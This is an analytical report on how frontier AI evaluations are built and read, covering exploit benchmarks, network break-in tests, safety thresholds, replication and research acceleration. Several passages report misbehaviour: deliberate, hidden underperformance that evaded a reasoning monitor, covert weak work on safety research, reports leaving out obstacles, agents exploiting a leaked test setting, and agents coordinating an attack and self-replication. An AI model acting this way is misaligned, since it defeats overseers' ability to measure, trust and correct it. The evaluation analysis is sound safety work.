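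OpenAI's researchers chose the target. They had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on September 1 they set the model to work on those that remained. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". By OpenAI's count, the agents generated about 130 billion output tokens, over 9,000 times as many as Claude used to find its core algorithm for 3-SAT.

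The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. According to Willison, they had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, heavily. On August 15 they reached a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They published it just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

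Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had picked up the pair's approach. Both results used a smooth outside force, an approach that "almost nobody else" was working on, Buckmaster said in a statement quoted by Live Science. OpenAI also started only 17 days after the pair's breakthrough. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the pair's Codex prompts, which they had thought were private.

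OpenAI replied that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months to have influenced its system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the collaboration. OpenAI also says it contacted the two mathematicians after finishing its proof to offer a joint announcement, and it recognises that they solved the Euler problem first. The argument over credit is partly separate. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

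Nobody disputes that the system was exposed to some earlier work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the proof a milestone but noted that its strategy is closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI cites. Buckmaster likewise credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind this approach. Any mathematician could read their papers, and using them doesn't make the result less new. Unpublished prompts would be different, because they could have given the system part of a solution that nobody else had. Checking the proof in Lean can't show whether that happened, since a proof is valid wherever its ideas came from. To find out, somebody outside OpenAI would have to examine the model's training data and what the agents read.

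Even on OpenAI's account, the rumours may have helped in one way that a reproduction task does, by giving its researchers reason to believe the task was possible. They thought others had solved problems at this level, which presumably made it easier to justify spending millions of dollars. They were partly mistaken, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes.

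### Faster and better AI models

When AI research aims to make a model faster or raise its score, a machine can measure the result. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. In the first results, agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and were slightly ahead at eight hours.

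Kirgis and colleagues list several newer tests of this sort. In PostTrainBench (2026), an agent has a fixed time to improve small language models' performance on question-answering tests by post-training them, which means training them further after they have learned general language. The company Prime Intellect reported in 2026 that agents running a large automated search over training settings had beaten its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. That is a big change from the earlier experiment, in which o3-mini recovered less than half of each human speed-up even when given a description of it. But the two experiments had different set-ups, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of improvement.

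In another experiment, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one, and outdid a limited human effort. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, which describes its testing and abilities, doesn't mention this.

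The strength of a human baseline depends on how much time and computing power people had. An automated search can legitimately find better settings by trying far more of them than a person would, but beating the baseline then partly reflects the size of the search. A numerical score is also a weaker check than Lean because training runs vary by chance. If 1,000 changes have no real effect and the random variation follows a bell curve, the best one will typically look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the winning run several times.

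A measurable goal isn't always enough, since the agents in InnovationEval could measure their progress and still fell far short of the published technique. Automated search works best when small changes produce small gains that lead towards the goal, but a new technique may produce no gain until most of its parts are in place.

### Old and new browser flaws

A machine can also check security tests, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen material about older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. It reported scores on both versions when it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

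| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, older flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

Both of Sol's scores on the newer flaws come from the same page. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the lower score results from the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The higher score is the better guide to what Sol can do. Astra's score is about three and a half times that figure, compared with about seven times the lower one.

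The new set contains only 20 flaws, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. If the 20 are a random sample of such flaws, a score of 39% has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain a fall of 61 points, but it could explain much of the difference between 5.5% and 11.5%.

Memorization could explain some of the fall, but it would have to be extensive to explain it all. If Astra can solve 39% of each set without memorization and solved the rest of the older tasks from memory, the mixture formula used earlier for recall implies that it remembered the solution to every older task. Even if it remembered only the solutions to tasks it would otherwise have failed, that would be 61% of the older tasks. For Sol, the formula gives a recall rate of about 76%, using its higher score on the newer flaws. Such high rates are possible for flaws that people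 have written about in detail, but they make it likely that something else changed too.

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns that some may not let an attacker run code of their choosing, which is what counts as success, so a score of 100% may be impossible. If five of the 20 flaws cannot be exploited in this way, Astra's rate on the rest is 52%, and if ten cannot, it is 78%. The new set also covers one component across 13 recent releases of one browser, which may have better defences than the older software. Because Astra scored 100% on the older flaws, we cannot tell how much harder a task it could have managed there, and so how much of the fall comes from the tasks themselves.

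A cleaner test would pair each new flaw with an older one of similar difficulty in the same component. OpenAI could also compare a model whose training cutoff falls before the summer with one whose cutoff falls after it, since only the second could have learned about these flaws in training.

The comparison shows that Astra's 100% poorly predicts its success on recent flaws, but also that Astra could exploit many flaws so recent that little had been written about them. The task still specified each flaw, but Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

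Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides an outside check using FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware that includes finding unknown flaws. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "elite". Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, so the difficulty labels seem to be a poor guide to what an AI finds difficult. Differences between old and new flaws that look minor to people could likewise greatly affect a model's score.

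### A network with no planted way in

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a security test with no reference answer. Its earlier simulated networks contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find, but the new network, Zero Energy, had no such route (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

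GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts, with no human help. That result implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% under these conditions. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of the institute's easier networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

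The models had no internet access, and the designers had not planted a solution that could have leaked. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute described the models' work as "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its simulated networks before.

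A setup error made the task easier than intended by giving the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result is therefore good evidence that they can move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't reflect what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

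Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, which matters especially when comparing this task with other checkable ones. An agent could make a mistake, see that it had failed and try something else with almost no penalty, just as it can with a proof. A real attacker might not be able to search by trial and error so freely, because a failed attempt on a live network might alert a security team that then blocks the next one.

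Some news coverage contrasted the five months the institute spent on Zero Energy with the five hours of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. No human team attempted the same break-in.

### Novelty or a checker

The autumn results make it hard to argue that novelty alone stops agents. GPT-6 Astra fell short of a complete replication on most of the published papers in PaperBenchX, while in the same season OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems settled previously unanswered questions. An agent's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one seems to predict its success better than whether the answer already exists.

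Money explains only part of the difference between these successes and the failed shadow evaluations. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 each for model use. But the median Zero Energy break-in cost far less than $3,000. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the 14 million tokens Claude used to find its 3-SAT algorithm would cost $700. That excludes input tokens and any failed attempts at other problems, so the full cost of the search may have been much higher.

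The models also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed its shadow evaluation and every attempt at Zero Energy, so a clear check didn't make up for its weaker abilities, although the institute acknowledges that more time or different prompting might have helped. Newer models might also do better on open-ended research, but the uniform failures in Welleck's October study are a reason to doubt it.

These tasks had both a checker and a settled goal, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Mathematicians had stated the open problems, speedrun competitors had set the standard a model must reach, and the UK institute had decided what would count as a break-in. Paper replication is a partial comparison because it usually has a settled goal but no reliable automatic check. Agents still find it difficult, which suggests that checking matters in its own right. A better experiment would give agents the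 same novel problem with and without access to the checker, and evaluators would use the checker to grade the final answers in both cases.

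## What the gap means for claims about dangerous autonomy

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was not good enough at AI research to need the safeguards its safety framework requires for that ability. Eleven weeks later, it decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough to need them. Such decisions rest partly on agent tests. A company may wrongly treat a high score for rebuilding existing work as proof that a model can do research alone, or it may dismiss the score and overlook a model that could do serious harm using only what people already know.

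### The thresholds and the tests behind them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) has two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews separate reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

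Anthropic has used a doubling in the speed of progress as a threshold, where OpenAI uses a fivefold increase, as the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a model that could, at a similar cost, replace any team of Google researchers working on AI algorithms.

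None of these versions has a separate threshold for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running there. OpenAI lists replication as a subject for further research. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold in 2024 with a more general check on autonomy, and Google DeepMind dropped its own when it revised its first framework in 2025.

The research thresholds describe what happens to a whole company over months, which no benchmark measures directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on five smaller tests instead.

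| Test | What the agent has to do | What it can measure itself against |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the cause of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments | Nothing public, but researchers had already found each fault |
| KernelGen 1P | Write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | A baseline, with tests of speed and correctness |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard faster | A baseline |
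| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours | The benchmark it has to raise |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science competition problems | Up to three looks at its test score |

Of the five tests, the debugging test is the closest to reproduction, because the agent has to rediscover something that OpenAI's researchers already knew. GPT-6 Astra found 32 of 41 faults (78.05%), which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The other four tests are verifiable tasks with no single right answer. None of the five is open-ended, though six of the debugging tasks are partly so, because the agent has to notice that a model is misbehaving, or that something is wrong with its training, without being told what to look for.

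The scoring rules also limit what the tests can show. The NanoGPT score is the share of the baseline's training time that the agent saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. On PostTrainBench Lite, an agent gets full marks for matching a version of the model that people had already trained to follow instructions, with no extra credit for surpassing it. OpenAI acknowledges that success on NanoGPT would not show that a model could design and run training on the scale of the company's leading models.

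These tests fit the High threshold better than the Critical one because they lack open-ended tasks. That lack matters much more for a superhuman research scientist, who would also have to decide which problems to work on, than for an engineering assistant, who works on problems that somebody else has chosen and can usually measure.

For the other two companies, the evidence has also come mainly from verifiable tasks. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, the set of seven research-engineering problems, to assess Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic has had to look beyond such tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring so well on most of Anthropic's automatic tests that the company could no longer use them to show that the model was below the lower threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level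 researcher within three months. Their judgment covered open-ended work, but it was a forecast by people who had helped build the product or had used it, and nobody had set the model a research project and graded the result.

The forum post criticizes OpenAI for deciding for itself whether its models meet its thresholds. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had tested. The same is true of the GPT-6 Astra card, which includes outside evaluations of biology and cybersecurity. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months count as several.

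As a remedy, it proposes halting when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. That threshold would be more precise and easier for outsiders to check. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. METR also scores its tasks automatically, so a long horizon would not show whether the model could do research that no program can score.

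### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Passing a reproduction test can be poor evidence that a model is dangerous, even when failing it would be good evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model can do AI research without people. They give it a reproduction test that a model with this ability would pass 95% of the time. A model without it would still pass 60% of the time, because the test supplies a goal and a way to check progress. For 1,000 such models, the expected results are:

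| Illustrative numbers | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 models with the ability | 190 | 10 |
| 800 models without it | 480 | 320 |
| Share that have the ability | 28% | 3% |

A pass raises the estimated chance that a model can do autonomous research only from 20% to 28%, because only 190 of the 670 models that pass have that ability. A failure lowers it to 3%, since 10 of the 330 models that fail have it. A company could reasonably cite a failure as a reason not to worry, but a newspaper that cited a pass as proof of autonomous research would usually be wrong.

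How reassuring a failure is depends on the 95% pass rate for capable models. If the evaluators gave the model too little time or poor tools, a capable model might pass only 70% of the time. Then 60 of the 200 capable models would fail, along with 320 of the others, and the estimated chance that a model that failed is capable would be about 16%, only slightly lower than before the test.

An open-ended test could have the opposite strengths. Suppose a capable model produces good research 60% of the time and an incapable one does so by luck 5% of the time. A pass would raise the estimated probability that the model is capable from 20% to 75%, while a failure would lower it only to about 10%. Evaluators who want to be able to confirm or rule out the danger need both kinds of test.

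A reproduction test becomes less useful as models improve, even if they still lack the dangerous ability. If the pass rate among models without that ability rises from 60% to 95%, a pass no longer changes the estimated chance that a model has it, and failures become too rare to reassure anyone. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic's automatic tests.

A model able to do new research also may not pass a reproduction test nearly every time. The contrast between OpenAI's mathematical results and GPT-6 Astra's paper replications suggests that a model might speed up some part of AI research by finding new methods while failing to reproduce other people's. For such a model, the first figure could be far below 95% even with generous time and tools.

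GPT-6 Astra's results show how easily a test can miss what a model can do. In one test of practical biology knowledge, it refused many of the questions and answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI had set using experts' answers. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

Scores can also understate a model's ability, because a model could fail on purpose. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if the model did this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows what the model can do when instructed, not that it held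 back on the tests of AI research. In November, however, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Sorting the threats by what they need

How much a reproduction score should worry anyone also depends on the threat. Some kinds of harm need nothing new.

| Threat | What the model has to be able to do |
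|---|---|
| Attacking systems through known flaws | Reproduce or adapt existing exploits |
| Copying itself to new machines | Carry out mostly familiar engineering, and get money and lasting access |
| Breaking into well-defended systems | Find new flaws, though it can check whether each exploit works |
| Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Supply existing knowledge and practical troubleshooting |
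| Speeding up AI research | Disputed: either open-ended judgment or only engineering that a program can score |

For attacks on known flaws, memorization is part of the danger. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra was given a description of a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and could not exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from the following year, sketched an attack based on it, and took control of the program. OpenAI treats this as a sign that contamination may have inflated the score. That is right if the score is meant to predict success against new flaws. But a remembered exploit would work just as well for an attacker targeting a company that hasn't updated its software, so subtracting the effect of memory would understate this threat.

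The frameworks already draw a similar distinction in biology. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices with known threats, while its Critical threshold concerns help for experts with new ones. On ReproBAIT, in which agents rebuild published AI tools for biology, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On four tests of predicting biological results, three of them using unpublished laboratory data, it fell short of every threshold for Critical. On one, which involved predicting how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of novelty, but a company that had looked only at ReproBAIT would have had a much poorer basis for judging the Critical threshold.

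Autonomous replication seems to consist mainly of known steps. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides it into obtaining a model's weights, running them on new computers, acquiring money and computing power, and staying on those computers over time. The benchmark has 65 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had at least an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 groups, and on the hardest versions of nine. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

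A model that succeeds 7% of the time on a single attempt has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. That may be enough for a job it can retry unnoticed, such as writing a program, but not for one where the first failure alerts somebody. Testing the tasks separately also doesn't measure how well a model could do the whole job. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would get through all four only 13% of the time.

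The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% two years earlier. Current models are much stronger still, so the failures in the original study are weak evidence about what they can do. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what happens after the first copy is running, when a model would have to pay its bills and respond to people trying to shut it down. Nobody can write complete instructions for that, and a test that ends when the copy starts doesn't cover it.

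Events outside planned tests give some idea of how agents behave without direction. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the agents also turned an outside service into a message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents coordinated their work for days without a human directing them. This weakens the argument that agents would need somebody to lay out the steps before they could copy their own weights and survive, though it doesn't show that a model can do this.

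Breaking into well-defended systems does require something new. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute built its simulated company network to test for this, and that both models broke in. OpenAI ran a similar trial on widely used software. Its experts supervised GPT-6 Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. The model had the software's source code, web access and up to 64 subagents. It broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, using previously unreported flaws. When the experts found that this build lacked some of the normal defences, they asked the model to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

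OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity therefore doesn't depend on reproduction tasks, so the objection that such tasks overstate autonomy largely doesn't apply to it. The agents didn't have to decide what would count as success, but a real attacker wouldn't need them to.

### Does faster AI research need judgment?

The last row of the table is the hardest to settle. On one view, AI research speeds up when agents can do enough measurable engineering. Companies improve models by making training code faster, choosing better data and tuning the training process, and a program can score all of these. If agents can run thousands of experiments and score each one, they may not need to be good at choosing which ideas to try.

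An agent that can try and discard hundreds of ideas can make progress even if few of them are good, as an example from mathematics shows. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. The model had not proved the full hypothesis at that point, but it improved an important partial result, raising the share of the zeros known to lie where the hypothesis predicts from about 42% to more than 66%. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that it generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents.

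Kirgis and colleagues hold the other view, that the bottleneck is choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle them and recognising when an approach has failed. In their shadow evaluations, the agents started with reasonable hypotheses but were weak at the other two. Kirgis and colleagues describe one way AI might speed up its own development, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and then judge the results. If the agents return work that nobody can use, delegating more projects doesn't help much.

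A new benchmark tests part of the first view. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present 45 tasks from across the development of language models, written with the help of about 60 researchers. Each gives the agent working code to improve, a script for checking progress as often as it likes, and up to 12 hours on an H100 processor. The final score comes from a hidden test and measures how much of the distance between the starting point and a perfect result the agent has covered:

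score = (agent's result − baseline) / (perfect result − baseline)

The tasks are novel and verifiable, with a settled goal but no known best answer. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 percentage points available, for a score of 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score of the 13 models at 29.7%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, no system averaged more than 6.2%.

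Yi and Gosai conclude that AI systems cannot yet improve themselves in a sustained way. They report that agents working on scored tasks stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and tried shortcuts. These are failures of judgment, which suggests that agents need judgment even when a task has a score.

The percentages are hard to interpret, though, partly because a perfect result may be impossible. One of the measures is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zero counts as perfect, but no model can predict ordinary text without error. If a small model began with a loss of 3.3 and an agent reduced it to 3.1, the agent would have covered only 6% of the distance to zero, yet researchers could regard that as a large gain. The announcement also gives no scores for human experts, so 29.7% could be above or well below what a good researcher would achieve in the same time.

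The conclusion is also an attempt to rule out a danger. It rests on a hypothesis, which Yi and Gosai state openly, that a system capable of improving itself would have to be good at tasks like these. That seems more plausible than the same assumption about replicating papers, because these tasks come directly from the work of building models. But a system might get most of its effect from a few kinds of task. Agents made more progress on infrastructure and on the later stages of training, and a company could use them there and leave pre-training to people.

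The two views may differ less over judgment than over how much processor time it takes to test an idea. Suppose one idea in 100 works. If each test takes eight processor-hours, an agent with no judgment finds a good idea after 800 hours on average, which a large company could easily spare. If each test takes 80,000 hours, the same search takes 8 million, and an agent with enough judgment to raise the success rate to one in ten would save 7.2 million of them. Small experiments take much less time, but improvements found on small models don't always carry over to large ones, so somebody still has to decide which are worth testing at full size.

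If small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, the first view is mostly right, and scores on verifiable tasks are a fair warning of faster progress. Otherwise, the scores are weaker evidence. None of OpenAI's five tests measures how well small experiments predict large ones, and RSI Bench limits each run to 12 processor-hours, which is far too little to find out.

### What companies report about their own speed

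In principle, companies that use agents for research every day have better evidence than any benchmark. If agents' ability to do measurable engineering were enough to speed up research, these companies should already be moving faster.

Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

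A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be accurate, though they sound contradictory. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress steady that would otherwise have slowed. We can't tell from a steady index what would have happened without that help. Models may also have improved between the measurements behind the October statement and the November interview, and an interview remark needn't meet the standard of a formal assessment.

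Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's strongest statement about itself, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released outside the company that meets the High threshold for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. Taken literally, the rating means that Astra helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good engineer would, relative to how they worked in 2024. It doesn't mean that progress has become several times faster, since an extra engineer doesn't help much if the researcher is waiting for a training run to finish.

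GPT-6 Astra, which is below OpenAI's threshold, scored 24.9% on RSI Bench, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is above it, scored 29.7%. OpenAI didn't base its decision on this benchmark, but the modest difference illustrates how a threshold turns gradual change into a yes or no. A model just below the threshold may be nearly as useful as one above it.

The company has released other information separately. When it introduced GPT-6 Astra, it said that other models had for the first time played a significant role in supervising its training, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Such claims, like the earlier one about GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, would be more useful in the safety documents, where readers could compare them with the test results.

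Kirgis and colleagues cite Anthropic's June post *When AI Builds Itself* as a sign that automated AI research is an explicit premise of the leading companies. Anthropic's published figures on its own work are older and come from a 2025 survey, in which 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated on average that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. People are not very good at judging such gains. In a METR trial that year, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a reason to prefer measured results to employees' impressions.

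Individuals can also save time with AI without their organisation benefiting. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira's own agents produced research faster than they could review it. Researchers who can't trust an agent's reports have to inspect every project they delegate. GPT-6.2 Astra may add to this burden, because OpenAI found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

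The evidence from inside companies therefore doesn't yet show the acceleration that the most alarming reading of verifiable scores would predict. It doesn't confirm the other view either, because a shortage of computing power, slow review or poor judgment by agents could each produce a steady trend. If the obstacle is poor judgment, a better model could remove it suddenly, whereas a shortage of computing power might keep progress gradual even with excellent agents.

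### Reporting that would narrow the gap

Evaluators could make it easier to tell what a score implies by changing how they report results in several ways. The simplest change is to disclose the aids. For each task, they could state whether the agent had a settled goal, a way to check its progress, reason to believe that success was possible, and a chance to have seen the answer. This takes a few lines and no extra runs. But it doesn't show how much each aid mattered, which would require running the task with and without it, and evaluators can't disclose an aid they haven't noticed. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, agents were not supposed to know how many of five candidate proteins would work, but some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred the number from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

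Comparing scores on old and new tasks shows whether a model does as well on material it can't have seen. OpenAI did this for browser exploits and found a large drop. The new tasks go out of date when the next model is trained, so evaluators have to keep replacing them. They also need many tasks. With 20 in each set and success rates near 50%, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 200 tasks in each set. Even then, a lower score on the new tasks may only mean that they are harder.

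Privately written tasks avoid some of these problems. SRE-Bench tests whether agents can work out how a program functions without its source code. It uses 19 programs written for the test, compiled in different ways to make 262 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a high score on unpublished programs is good evidence that this skill doesn't depend on remembering particular programs. But writing such programs takes skilled work, and 19 of them provide much less variety than 262 would. Astra's score also leaves almost no room for the test to measure further improvement.

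Screens for memorization are easy to run but miss a lot, since a model can remember how a program works without reciting its text. Comparing the model's solution with the intended one would probably not have revealed that it had recalled the Chrome flaw, because the two solutions were different, so somebody had to read what the agent did. Before correcting for memory, an evaluator should also say which threat the result is about, because the correction makes sense for predicting new discoveries but not for assessing known attacks.

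Evaluators should be equally open about budgets. A score is more informative if the report gives the time, money and number of attempts, and shows whether results were still improving when the run ended. OpenAI plots several of its results against the number of tokens used and warns that all of them are lower bounds. Long runs take a lot of computing time. RSI Bench made 13 models attempt 45 tasks three times each, with a maximum of 12 processor-hours per attempt, for a total of up to about 21,000 processor-hours. A larger budget also doesn't help an agent that stops early, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did with most of their money unspent. Evaluators can't know what a determined attacker would spend, so they have to choose a limit and justify it.

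Checking for cheating takes further work. Before a task enters RSI Bench, agents try to break its scoring program, four leading models attempt the task three times each, another model reads the records for rule-breaking, and two researchers review the task. Hundreds of proposals produced 45 tasks. These checks make the scores more trustworthy, but they don't make the tasks more open-ended.

Open-ended trials graded by experts are the most direct remedy, but they are also the hardest to scale. Each attempt in a shadow evaluation takes days of experts' time and thousands of dollars. The graders may also be biased, and a handful of projects is too few to give a reliable success rate.

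AI companies are well placed to run more of them. Every week they finish research projects that nobody outside has seen, and OpenAI already uses such work in its debugging test. It could give an agent the question behind a finished project and have the researchers grade the answer before the project becomes public. That would be a much more direct test of the ability the Critical threshold describes than a small training task with a score. But the company would then be choosing the questions, grading the answers and deciding whether its own model was too dangerous to release. Outside evaluators would need to select the projects and help grade the answers, so the company would have to show them research it would rather keep secret.
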